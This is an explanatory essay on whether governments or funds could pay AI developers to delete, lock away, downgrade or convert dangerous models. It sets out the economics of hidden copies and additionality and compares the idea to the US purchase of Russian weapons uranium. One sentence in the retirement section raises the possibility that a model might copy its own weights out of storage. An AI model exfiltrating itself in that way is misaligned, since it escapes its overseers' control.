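# Paying to retire or convert dangerous AI models

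## What would be bought, from whom, and why anyone would pay

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy uranium from dismantled Russian nuclear warheads. Russia would first dilute it from highly enriched uranium (HEU, usable in a bomb) to low-enriched uranium (LEU, usable as reactor fuel). American power stations ran partly on this fuel for the next twenty years.

A similar arrangement for AI would pay whoever holds a dangerous model to delete it, lock it away, or turn it into something safer. The buyer might be a government, a charitable fund or an international body. Nobody has tried this, so it is unclear whether payment would work. That depends a good deal on what sort of thing an AI model is.

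### Why a model outlasts its training

A modern AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. A training process sets them automatically, adjusting them over and over using huge quantities of text and other data until the model's output is good enough. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't wipe out the work. The final weights are the product, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable chips can run the model.

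Training a frontier model (one at the leading edge of ability) takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts training at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation. A cluster of only a few GPUs can then run the model. The top models whose weights are public are about one terabyte each, according to Barnett, so one fits on a portable hard drive.

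If a government switched off every large training cluster tomorrow, it would prevent new models but leave the existing ones as capable as before. A purchase scheme targets the existing stock of models. The uranium deal also targeted an existing stock, in that case warheads, but Russia no longer had the uranium it delivered. The seller of a model can hand over the file and still keep a copy (economists call this a non-rival good). Barnett describes the verifiable deletion of weights as an unsolved problem.

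Another difference is that the stock loses its rarity quickly. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If a model needed 100,000 GPUs to train, a rival could train its equal in the same time a year later with about 33,000 at the low estimate, or fewer than 2,000 at the high one. Someone who pays to retire a model is therefore buying a delay of uncertain length before another developer makes a similar one, and the price should probably reflect that.

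### Which abilities count as dangerous

Developers already set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the "if-then commitments" in their safety frameworks, in which a developer names a threshold in advance and promises particular responses if a model reaches it. Amazon's framework, for example, sets thresholds for the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for offensive cyber operations, and for automated AI research. The test is whether the ability could cause significant harm to the public if someone misused it. In 2025 several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they couldn't rule out that further testing would show it had crossed a threshold.

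Barnett uses a much broader definition. A model is "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop a system that would, or if someone could modify it to do either. This breadth makes sense because a model that speeds up AI research may be harmless in itself and still lead to a harmful successor. But a buyer who adopted this definition could end up trying to buy a large share of the industry's best products.

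Even the narrow definition covers valuable models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make frontier models useful seem to be the same ones that make them dangerous in the wrong hands. Because of this overlap, holders would want payment, and it matters a great deal whether they must give up the whole model or only some of its capabilities.

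### Three things a buyer could ask for

Suppose a company has trained a model but not released it, and finds in testing that the model can break into well-defended computer networks with little human help.

Retirement would end all use of the model. The company would either delete every copy or lock the copies away where nobody can run them. The industry uses the word more loosely to mean withdrawal from service. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 as released in June 2024 and retired in October 2025. A company can withdraw a model from service without deleting its weights, and Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should break that commitment if a model turns out to have sufficiently dangerous abilities, because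 an outsider might steal the stored weights or the AI might copy them out itself. A company would more readily agree to lock the weights away than to delete them, because it could hope to get them back one day, but the buyer would be left with the risk that someone steals them.

At least one developer would consider deleting a model without being paid. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework that lists deleting "the model and its components" as a possible last resort, and criticizes the framework for not specifying well enough what would trigger deletion.

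Under a downgrade, the model stays in use with the dangerous ability removed or weakened. The company in the example might train its model further until it no longer produces working attack code, then sell it as a general assistant. Researchers call this training unlearning. The downgrade's value to a buyer depends on what it would take to restore the ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists reliable unlearning as a research goal, and warns that the safeguards on models with public weights are relatively easy to remove.

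Conversion goes further by turning the model into a safer product that can be sold. The company might rebuild it as a service that scans the software of hospitals and banks for flaws and proposes repairs. This option most resembles converting weapons uranium into reactor fuel, because sales could cover part of the cost. But finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to attack it. The converted model might keep most of its dangerous ability behind limits on what customers can ask, and reversing the conversion would then cost little.

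A company paid to downgrade, convert or retire a model could secretly keep a copy of the original file.

Suppose, for illustration, that the company expects to earn $3 billion from the model unchanged and $2 billion from the downgraded version. Ignoring any fear of a disaster or a lawsuit, its reservation price (the lowest payment it would accept) is $3 billion for retirement and $1 billion for the downgrade. A buyer worried only about cyber-attacks would choose the downgrade if it trusted the downgrade to work.

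### Who could sell

A company with an unreleased model is the simplest seller, though it isn't obvious who inside the company could agree to the sale. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to close the company, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft would resist and might well replace him with someone who preferred to keep making money. The essay concludes that governments should not build plans on the consent of AI companies at all. But its example gives some reason to think a payment could matter, since it could compensate people who object to losing money.

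An open-weight developer, which publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, has something to sell only until it publishes them. Afterwards it cannot take access back, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* notes, and users can copy, alter and pass on the model without its knowledge. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical know-how relevant to biological weapons. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. A buyer concerned with that ability would have had to pay three companies in at least two countries.

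States may hold models in military or intelligence computing centres. They would want to be paid for whatever security they thought a model gave them, and Barnett expects some would refuse to let inspectors into these sites. Thieves are the least promising sellers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. Paying a thief to delete a stolen model would be paying a ransom, and the buyer could not be sure that the thief hadn't kept a copy.

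### Why a buyer might pay

The main reason to pay is that the holder of a dangerous model gets the profits but bears only part of the harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) analyzes this problem for companies racing to build more capable systems. With three companies in the race, each counts only a third of the extra danger its speed creates for all three, and none counts losses that fall on the public. A government that counts those losses could rationally pay a company more for restraint than restraint costs the company.

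In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing companies pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all three, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. Gan presents these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts, and takes the 75 percent from another group's worked example. The scenario is more useful for showing how competition affects the risk. Averaged over the two ways of doing the calculation, competition for commercial leadership accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk, or 44 percent if the racing risk starts at 25 percent. When only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the world gets much less than the full benefit.

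Gan models the speed of research, not the sale of finished models, but both results seem to apply to sales too. A payment would have to compensate a company for losing its chance to win the market, which could be very expensive, and paying only one company would improve safety less than the size of the payment suggests.

A government could order its companies to stop, or tax them, instead of paying them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares ways to increase ordinary safety spending. In its model, fines and audits raise that spending without using public money, but they reduce the profits from using AI and so may slow its adoption. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, but someone has to fund them. The model leaves out catastrophic risk, so it is little help in judging how large a payment would make sense here. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023)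 summarises earlier modelling, which found that taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk under certain conditions, but that only the taxes can suppress too much innovation.

The case for paying looks better across borders, where the buyer has no power to give orders. The United States was in that position when it bought Russian uranium. The politics are also hardest there. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports a US Treasury remark that "We can't pause", because China won't. A government that reasons this way is unlikely to pay its own companies to give up their best models, and may well want to keep any model it buys for itself, which would add another holder of the weights.

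### How far the idea has got

No government, fund or international body is known to run a scheme of this kind, and no full published design had been found by late 2026. Related ideas exist, but they are scattered.

The most direct proposals are informal. In online discussions of AI risk, people have suggested buying up and closing most of the projects that aim at human-level AI, at least in the West. One person compared this to buying coal mines to leave the coal in the ground, and wondered whether a trillion dollars would be enough and whether new organisations would immediately fill the gap. Others who want to dismantle AI chip factories have mentioned government buyouts, or compensation for the companies that would lose business. These remarks are only a sentence or two long and include no contract, price or method of checking.

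Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, make a more developed proposal that borrows from climate policy. They would tax each AI product according to its assessed potential to help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Developers could offset the tax by contributing to the fight against such weapons, for instance by funding research or building detection tools, and governments could reward responsible companies with tax credits and easier trade in chips. Pan and Cheng concede that it may be impossible to quantify the risk reliably. Their offsets could easily be extended to include a credit for deleting a dangerous model, but they don't propose this. A proposal on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what one of them could pay. This ought to lower the price a holder asks for giving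 up a dangerous model, since keeping it would become more costly.

Most current plans for restraint do not include payment. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* relies on government mandates and outside auditors, and reduces the financial harm to companies by letting them earn revenue. One option would require them to devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to serving outside customers. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) would put the two companies under public ownership and rejects a "golden parachute" for executives or investors. *A frontier AI company should shut down* calls for a company to close voluntarily, because closing would show governments that its fears were sincere. A large payment would undermine that message, because onlookers could attribute the closure to the money.

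There is no existing scheme to observe, so the evidence has to come from studying its parts separately. Economic theory helps explain when a payment changes what a holder would have done anyway, which is the problem of additionality. The uranium purchase, buybacks and payments for cutting pollution show what buyers got for their money when the goods were physical. Payments to criminals for deleting stolen data are closer in one respect, because the seller can keep a copy, as the holder of a model could. The evidence from AI consists of the record of models that companies have withdrawn, technical work on proving that a file is gone, and experiments on removing abilities from a model. None of that AI evidence comes from a case in which someone paid a holder to give up a dangerous model, so any estimate of what a payment would achieve relies partly on analogy.

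## Economic theory: when a payment changes what a holder does

A company that is paid to delete a model decides first whether to sign the contract and later whether to delete the files. A payment can be large enough to persuade the company to sign and still give it no reason to delete the files.

### Signing and deleting

Let K be what the model is worth to its holder if it keeps it. This includes expected profits and any military use or prestige, less the costs of storage, lawsuits and accidents. Let P be the price on offer. A holder who means to delete the model gets P by selling and K by refusing, so it sells only if

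P ≥ K

K is the reservation price, which was $3 billion for the company in the earlier example.

Now suppose the company has sold. Let D be the value to it of a hidden copy, p the chance that someone detects the copy, and F what the company loses if caught, through fines, prosecutions and departing customers. If it deletes every copy, it ends up with P. If it hides one, it still has P, gains D, and on average loses p × F. So it deletes only if

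P ≥ P + D − pF

P is on both sides and cancels, which leaves

D ≤ p × F

The size of the payment makes no difference to whether the company deletes. It has the money either way.

Suppose a hidden copy is worth $2 billion. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding it, the penalty must be at least $10 billion to deter hiding. If they have a 2 percent chance, it must be at least $100 billion. Few companies could pay that, and a company that would go bankrupt first can ignore the part of the fine it could never pay. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on the chance of detection, and so on inspection technology. Repeated inspections can raise that chance over time. Twelve independent monthly checks, each with a 2 percent chance of finding the copy, have a combined chance of about 21 percent.

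The buyer can bring the price back into the calculation by holding some of it back. Suppose it withholds an amount H and pays it later only if no copy has turned up. An honest company still receives P in total, if it trusts the buyer to pay. A cheat now stands to lose H as well as F, so the condition becomes

D ≤ p × (F + H)

If the buyer withholds the entire $3 billion price, the other penalties need to reach $7 billion instead of $10 billion when p is 20 percent. When p is 2 percent, they still need to reach $97 billion. A buyer that can't punish anyone would have to withhold $10 billion even when p is 20 percent, which is more than three times what the model is worth to its holder. A deposit of the company's own money would have the same effect without raising the price, but the company would need to have the money.

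A holder that plans to cheat by keeping a copy will sell for less than K, because it isn't giving up the whole value of the model. It will accept any price above K − (D − pF). If K is $3 billion, D is $2 billion, p is 2 percent and F is $10 billion, that minimum is $1.2 billion. A buyer who takes the lowest bids may therefore be choosing the companies that intend to cheat.

The condition assumes that the holder decides by comparing average payoffs, which real companies and governments don't quite do, but it is still useful for comparing sellers. A state that can run a model secretly in a military computing centre has a large D, and F may be small because nobody can fine it.

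### What the money adds

Paying even an honest seller may achieve nothing, if it was going to delete the model anyway. Suppose a fund offers $1 billion for any model that can break into well-defended networks, and five companies have one. Three were about to scrap theirs because newer versions had replaced them. The fourth values its model at $0.8 billion and the fifth at $3 billion. Four companies accept, the fund spends $4 billion, and only one of the four deletions is additional (would not have happened without the payment). The fifth company keeps its model, the most valuable of the five. If the fund raises its offer to $3 billion, all five accept, and it spends $15 billion for two additional deletions in total.

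The fund would do better to pay each company exactly what its model is worth to that company. But only the company knows that value, and one that was about to scrap its model has an incentive to hide this. A fixed offer therefore attracts the companies that would lose least by giving up their models. This is a particular problem with AI because more profitable models tend to be more dangerous, so a fixed offer will tend to attract the less dangerous ones.

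*Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad 2012) shows that buying from the people with least to lose can be the best policy available. Its model has a group of countries that is harmed by the world's burning of fossil fuel, and other countries that ignore the harm. If the group burns less fuel, the price falls and the others burn more. Digging up less raises the price, so the others dig up more. Economists call this leakage, and most of the estimates Harstad cites put it at 5 to 25 percent of the original cut in emissions.

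Harstad then lets countries trade the right to exploit deposits before they set their policies. The group buys the foreign deposits that are barely profitable to exploit, which their owners sell cheaply. After that, a small rise in the fuel price doesn't increase foreign supply, because the group owns the deposits that a higher price would have opened up. The group can therefore cut its own production without leakage. Once the countries have made every mutually beneficial trade, the outcome is the best possible for all of them together, even though some never joined the group.

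The result depends on deposits being "tangible, well defined, and possible to protect", as Harstad puts it. A model file fails at least the last of these conditions, because the buyer can't protect a copy it doesn't know about. Two other differences seem to me harder to fix.

A ton of coal does the same damage whichever mine it comes from, so a group that buys mines to close them loses nothing by choosing the least profitable ones. But the AI model that is worth least to its holder is probably also the weakest. Unlike a coal seam, a retired model can also be replaced, because another developer can train a new one. When a company withdraws a popular model, its customers move to rivals, who then have more money and more reason to train a replacement.

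Harstad lists a similar problem with coal. A country may search for new deposits just to sell them to the group, even though it would never have mined them. An AI company could likewise profit from training a dangerous model just to sell it, as long as the fund paid more than the training cost. If training costs $500 million and the fund pays $1 billion, the company makes $500 million from a model that no one else would buy. It also keeps the know-how, so the next model should cost less to train. Harstad's remedy is to buy the potential deposits too, or to pay countries not to search. For AI, that would mean paying everyone able to train such a model. Refusing to buy any model trained after a fixed date would be cheaper, if developers believed the buyer would stick to it. Evidence on how often sellers respond this way has to come from the record of buybacks and pollution payments.

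The coal model is also relevant to who would contribute to a purchase fund. In a simple version with identical countries, three join the group when there is no market in deposits. If the group must compensate other countries for all their losses, the price is so high that only two join. If it only has to compensate the fuel producers, the price is lower, and under some conditions every country joins.

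### Paying someone to hold back

Some holders could earn more from a buyer's fear of the model than from using or selling it. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) worked out how a seller would do this, starting from the case of Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. Neither the United States nor Russia wanted the missiles, but both feared that someone else might get them. In 1994 Ukraine received $350 million from the United States towards dismantling nuclear weapons, $350 million in economic aid, and a further $200 million from President Clinton. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt.

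The model has one seller, one indivisible object and several possible buyers. Each buyer gains from owning the object and is harmed if another buyer owns it, and the harm depends on who the owner is. Buyers can refuse to pay, but they can't avoid the harm by staying out of the sale. In the simpler version, everyone knows all the values. The seller announces the rules in advance and can commit to following them.

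In an example with invented numbers, country C would gain $1 billion from having a weapon, but this would cost country A $3 billion and country B $2 billion. A and B have no use for the weapon themselves. The seller tells them that C will get it if either refuses to pay. A will pay almost $3 billion to prevent this and B almost $2 billion, so the seller collects nearly $5 billion and keeps the weapon. Selling to C would have brought in $1 billion. More generally, when the total harm from any sale exceeds the buyer's gain, the seller does best by not selling and charging each country nearly as much as it would lose from the sale that would harm it most.

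If A refuses to pay, the seller would rather take almost $2 billion from B to stop the sale than carry out its threat to sell to C for $1 billion. If A works this out, it has no reason to pay. Jehiel and colleagues acknowledge that the seller's profits depend on threats it may not want to carry out, and that the analysis becomes more complicated when the seller can't commit itself.

When each buyer's values are private, the seller can still charge buyers who get nothing. In one example with two buyers, each buyer's gain from owning the object is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and so is the harm its ownership would do to the other. The seller earns about 1.11 on average, and even a buyer with no chance of getting the object pays 3/8. Without the harm, the best auction would earn about 0.42. Private information also means the seller may sell to a buyer whose ownership does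 more harm than good, because a buyer's offer reflects its own gain and the seller can learn little from it about the harm to others.

An agreement among buyers not to pay is unstable if they can't compensate one another, because when the others stay away, a single buyer can get the object for slightly less than it is worth to that buyer. If they can compensate one another, they can usually do better by acting together. For AI, this is an argument for governments to negotiate jointly with a holder.

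The theory assumes there is only one object, but an AI model is a file that can be copied. The holder of a dangerous model could take money from A and B for not selling, secretly sell copies to C and others, and still have the model. In *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons*, Lu extends the theory to a seller who can destroy the object, and finds that the seller may destroy it if nobody buys, or threaten to destroy it to make buyers take part. Neither works as well with a file, because nobody can confirm that every copy is gone. Ukraine also had reasons to give up its nuclear weapons without being paid, since keeping them working would have cost more than $5 billion a year by one estimate, whereas an AI model costs very little to store.

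*The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2013) models a seller who owns something it is tempted to use up, such as a forest, and a buyer who only wants it left alone. If the buyer is sure to pay, the seller leaves the forest standing and waits for the money, so the buyer has no need to pay yet. If the seller is sure to cut, the buyer hurries to pay, so the seller has no reason to cut. Neither plan is stable, so each side acts unpredictably.

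A company with an unreleased dangerous model fits this pattern. In a stripped-down version of the game, the government first decides each year whether to buy, and if it doesn't, the company decides whether to release. Suppose release would earn the company $1 billion and cost the public $3 billion, and the price for deleting the model is $1.5 billion. Both sides count money a year away at 90 percent of its value now. The company is willing to wait only if waiting is worth as much as releasing, and that requires a chance b of a purchase next year such that

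1 = 0.9 × (1.5b + 1 − b)

This gives b of about 22 percent. Applying the same reasoning to the government gives a 9 percent chance of release in any year when it doesn't buy. Over time, about a quarter of such models would be released, although both sides would have gained from a sale at the start.

The incentives this creates are worse than the delay. If the company finds a way to make release worth $1.2 billion instead of $1 billion, the yearly chance of a purchase doubles to 44 percent. The seller in Harstad's model gains by making destruction more tempting, but not by making the forest more worth saving. An AI company in that position would prepare the launch, sign up customers and tell the government. Harstad mentions villagers in the Solomon Islands who had agreed to protect dolphins in return for money and killed as many as 900 when little of it arrived.

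These results hold only if the price is above what the seller would earn by cutting and the buyer can put off negotiating. Harstad calls both assumptions strong and crucial. If the buyer had to negotiate, the two sides would agree at once. A law requiring a government to make an offer for any model above some danger threshold would therefore remove the delay. But it would also guarantee companies a buyer for dangerous models, which would again give them a reason to build such models for sale.

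The game also ends when the buyer buys, but the sale of a model file may not end the matter, because a seller who kept a hidden copy can demand another payment. Renting may suit files better. A buyer who pays each year for a model to stay locked away can stop paying if a copy turns up, so each future payment works like the withheld money H. In Harstad's model, renting beats buying only when the harm is small relative to the seller's gain from cutting and guarding the good would cost the buyer much more than it costs the seller. An AI holder may well meet the condition on guarding costs, but the condition on harm would fail for the most dangerous models.

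### How much time a purchase buys

If the price is P and a rival catches up after L months, each month of delay costs P divided by L.

The lag depends on which rivals are left. Barnett's range for algorithmic progress, a factor of 3 to 60 a year, allows a rough estimate. If a rival had a tenth of the original developer's computing power and trained for the same length of time, it could match the model after about 25 months at the slow rate or about 7 months at the fast one. A rival with equal computing power that was just behind schedule might need only three months. The table applies these lags to the $3 billion model and to a case in which three companies have equivalent models and the buyer must pay all of them.

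| Months until a rival catches up | Cost per month, one seller | Cost per month, three sellers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| 7 | $430 million | $1.3 billion |
| 12 | $250 million | $750 million |
| 25 | $120 million | $360 million |

Sometimes the lag is close to zero, as it was in 2025 between OpenAI's best closed model and open-weight models on practical biology. Buying only the closed model would have barely delayed access to that ability.

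As rivals catch up, the hidden copy loses its value too, so D falls and the deletion condition becomes easier to meet. A buyer therefore needs to withhold its money only until rivals have matched the model.

Whether a month's delay is worth $430 million depends on what people do with it. One reason to value delay, given by Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, is that society can learn whether a technology is dangerous before becoming stuck with it. In their model economy, many sectors can switch to a new technology that may turn out to have disastrous uses. When a disaster strikes, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. It is best to adopt the technology in a sector only once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which is larger when the decision is harder to reverse. Making an AI model's weights public is almost impossible to reverse.

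Each month without a disaster makes the planner more optimistic, but only slowly. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, and that if it is, this would become apparent after two years on average. By the formula in Acemoglu and Lensman, the probability falls to about 16 percent after six months without a disaster and about 8 percent after two years. Society would therefore learn rather little this way from a seven-month delay. They also assume that learning is equally fast however few sectors use the technology, which is doubtful for a deleted model because nobody can study it any more. Delay might be more useful for practical preparation, such as fixing the software flaws that a model could exploit.

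### Paying compared with taxing

A tax on keeping a dangerous model can produce the same decision as a payment for giving it up. If a model is worth $3 billion to a company, either a tax or a payment of just over $3 billion would make the company give it up. But only the payment leaves the company with more money, so the prospect of a payment makes it more profitable to have a dangerous model in the first place, while the prospect of a tax makes it less profitable. A tax also avoids the additionality problem, because a company that was going to scrap its model anyway receives nothing.

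The tax doesn't solve the problem of hidden copies. A company that pretends to delete its model escapes the tax and gains D, but faces an expected loss of p × F. So a company deletes honestly only if D ≤ p × F, the same condition as before.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies may adopt a risky technology too fast, and that taxes set separately for each sector can fully correct this, though a single rule for all sectors generally can't. If regulators can't tailor the taxes, it may help to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough. To do this, a regulator must know the likely damage in each sector, which a buyer would also need to know to set a sensible price.

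Pan and Cheng favour a tax partly because it makes the developer responsible for reducing the risk, and the developer knows the model best and controls who can use it. They argue that a moderate tax wouldn't hold back innovation, because DeepSeek's methods cut the cost of language models by as much as 96 percent. But they suggest no rate, and a tax that didn't exceed K would leave the most profitable models in use. They would also put tariffs on countries that fail to control the risk. This would give the policy some influence abroad, but a government facing a powerful rival may still find it easier to pay.

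### What reducing the risk is worth

K sets the lowest price a seller will take. The highest price a buyer should pay depends on how much safety the purchase brings and what that safety is worth. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

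In the model, people spend ten years dividing their income between consumption and reducing the risk of a catastrophe, which may then kill everyone. With no spending, the risk is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises to 29.5 percent of GDP.

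Jones chose plausible values for these inputs and then varied them. Across 10 million simulations that leave out future generations, the best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is zero in 33.1 percent of them, mostly where the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in the main case, the best level would be zero even with a 1 percent risk. A purchase scheme could easily be that ineffective if it mainly bought models due for scrapping or if sellers kept copies. These spending levels cover every way of reducing the risk, so a government can't use them to decide how much to spend on buying models.

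The value of a life gives a rough test of whether a single purchase is worth its price. At $10 million per life, a $3 billion purchase has to save 300 lives on average. If only a quarter of purchases change what the holder would have done, and half of those sellers secretly keep a usable copy, each successful purchase has to save 2,400. If the buyer fears an attack that would kill a million people, a successful purchase has to lower the chance of that attack by about 2.4 in a thousand. If rivals catch up after seven months, most of that reduction has to come from what people do in that time.

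That sounds achievable for a truly dangerous model, but it is also why the price might not stay at $3 billion. A government that would gain $50 billion from a deletion could pay up to that much without ending up worse off. A holder who knows this and can convincingly threaten to release the model has little reason to settle for K.

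## The historical record: buying and converting weapons uranium

Russia's weapons uranium sold for far less than the cost of the harm it could have done. The United States and Russia priced it as reactor fuel, at roughly $600,000 for the uranium in one warhead. Russia halted deliveries several times, but mostly to get the commercial price it thought the two sides had agreed on.

### From a newspaper article to a contract

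Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the deal in the *New York Times* in October 1991. He suggested that the Soviet Union dilute the uranium from its dismantled warheads and sell it to power stations. The Soviet Union dissolved two months later, and most of its weapons material passed to a Russian government that was very short of money.

*Energy from Bombs* (Timbie, 2004), written by a State Department adviser who favoured the project, describes what followed. In the summer of 1992 the United States offered to buy 500 tonnes of HEU. The US Department of Energy, which then ran the American enrichment plants, would cut its own production and pay Russia what it saved, mostly on electricity. Officials signed a six-page agreement on 18 February 1993. Russia would convert 10 tonnes a year for five years and 30 tonnes a year for the next fifteen.

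The United States appointed the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which it owned until 1998, to handle the trade, and Russia appointed Tenex, the export arm of its atomic energy ministry. The companies agreed on terms in May 1993 but didn't sign until January 1994, because Ukraine wanted compensation for the uranium in 1,900 strategic warheads it was going to send to Russia. The United States advanced Russia $160 million to supply Ukraine with reactor fuel, and Russia repaid the advance in diluted uranium.

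*HEU Agreement*, an official chronology from the Office of Nuclear Fuel Supply Security, dates the first delivery to June 1995 and the halfway point to August 2005. Russia finished in December 2013, after converting 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU), enough for about 20,000 warheads, into nearly 15,000 tonnes of low-enriched uranium (LEU). For much of that time, the fuel produced about a tenth of American electricity.

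### Diluting uranium and undoing it

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that bombs and reactors depend on. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235 to between 4 and 5 percent for reactor fuel, or about 90 percent for weapons. Mixing enriched uranium with uranium that contains less uranium-235 lowers the share again.

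Russian workers cut the warhead metal into chips, burned the chips to make an oxide, purified it and turned it into a gas. They then mixed this gas with a much less enriched one, called blendstock. Natural uranium would have been the obvious blendstock, but the fuel would then have contained too much of two other isotopes. One is highly radioactive, which makes the fuel harder to handle, and the other absorbs neutrons in the reactor. Russia instead took depleted uranium left over from Cold War enrichment and enriched it to 1.5 percent. In a normal year it mixed 30 tonnes of HEU with 885 tonnes of this blendstock to make 915 tonnes of LEU:

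(30 × 90% + 885 × 1.5%) ÷ 915 ≈ 4.4%

All the uranium-235 from the warheads is still in the reactor fuel, so an enrichment plant can extract it. The industry measures enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). By the standard formula, separating the 915 tonnes of fuel back into 30 tonnes of weapons uranium and 885 tonnes of blendstock would take about 1.1 million SWU. Making 30 tonnes of weapons uranium from natural uranium takes about 5.8 million SWU, if the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Starting with the reactor fuel therefore saves about four-fifths of the work.

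GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has said that a nuclear explosive can be made with as little as 25 kilograms of HEU. To recover that much from the diluted product, a thief would need about 760 kilograms of it and an enrichment plant that could do about 900 SWU. That would be easy for a country with a large plant and probably impossible for a terrorist group. Dilution therefore gave good protection against thieves but little against Russia, which had large enrichment plants. The protection against Russia came from shipping the LEU to the United States, where power stations used it up.

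### The price and who paid it

USEC's starting price was $82.10 per SWU, or about $7.5 billion for the enrichment work in all 500 tonnes of HEU. GAO's *Implications of the U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (2000) estimated that, if the price stayed constant, the whole deal would be worth about $12 billion, with $8 billion for enrichment and $4 billion for natural uranium. By October 2000 USEC had paid about $1.6 billion for the enrichment work in LEU from 103 tonnes of HEU. Zarate's *How Much More Bomb Uranium Will Russia Blend Down?* (2008) projected that Russia would earn as much as $12 billion by the end of the deal.

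Most of this money came from power companies, which needed fuel anyway. USEC resold the Russian enrichment work to them at a higher average price than it had paid. The buyer therefore got most of its money back, which would not happen if a government bought an AI model to delete it.

The natural uranium caused the most trouble. A power company normally buys natural uranium from a mine and pays an enrichment company separately to enrich it. When USEC delivered Russian low-enriched uranium (LEU) to a customer, the customer still sent USEC the natural uranium it had bought elsewhere, and USEC had no use for it. This surplus was worth about a third as much as the Russian LEU. Under the contract, USEC would pay Russia for it only when someone used or sold it.

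Russia couldn't sell the natural uranium in the United States because of an older trade dispute. Soviet uranium had undercut American prices by as much as 70 percent, and in 1991 American producers and enrichment workers filed a complaint. The 1992 settlement exempted the enrichment work in diluted weapons uranium. But it banned new sales of Russian natural uranium while the market price was below $13 a pound, and the price stayed well below that.

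Fletcher Newton took part in the later negotiations on behalf of Cameco, a Canadian uranium company. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Fletcher Newton* (2026), part of a Columbia University history of the purchase, he recalls that the Russians had expected the Americans to buy everything. The Russian minister, Viktor Mikhailov, compared the arrangement to a tailor giving his customer the lining and leaving him to find the rest of the suit.

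Russia halted deliveries three times because it couldn't sell the natural uranium. Early equipment trouble and a shortage of suitable cylinders also delayed shipments. GAO's figures below show how far Russia fell behind the amended contract. The payments are for enrichment only.

| Year | HEU due for dilution (tonnes) | HEU diluted (tonnes) | Paid by USEC ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 10 | 6.1 | 92 |
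| 1996 | 12 | 12.0 | 182 |
| 1997 | 18 | 13.4 | 206 |
| 1998 | 24 | 19.1 | 300 |
| 1999 | 30 | 24.3 | 381 |

The American government tried several remedies. In 1994 it allowed Russia to sell natural uranium in joint deals with American producers, but few took place. A 1996 law gave Russia ownership of the surplus and a share of the American market that would grow from 4 percent in 1998 to 37 percent in 2009. Russia then agreed in June 1998 to sell most of the uranium to three Western companies. They backed out within a month because they had learned that USEC planned to sell a large stock of natural uranium. The American government had given USEC that uranium and was about to privatise the company.

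The parties agreed on a solution in March 1999. The United States paid $325 million for the natural uranium from the 1997 and 1998 deliveries and promised to keep 22,000 tonnes off the market for ten years. The Western companies got an option to buy most of the future supply at a market-linked price with a guaranteed minimum. Russia could take home whatever they didn't buy and use it for dilution. Congress had made the $325 million conditional on a long-term sales contract, according to the text of the transfer agreement on armscontrol.ru, so everyone had a reason to finish the negotiations.

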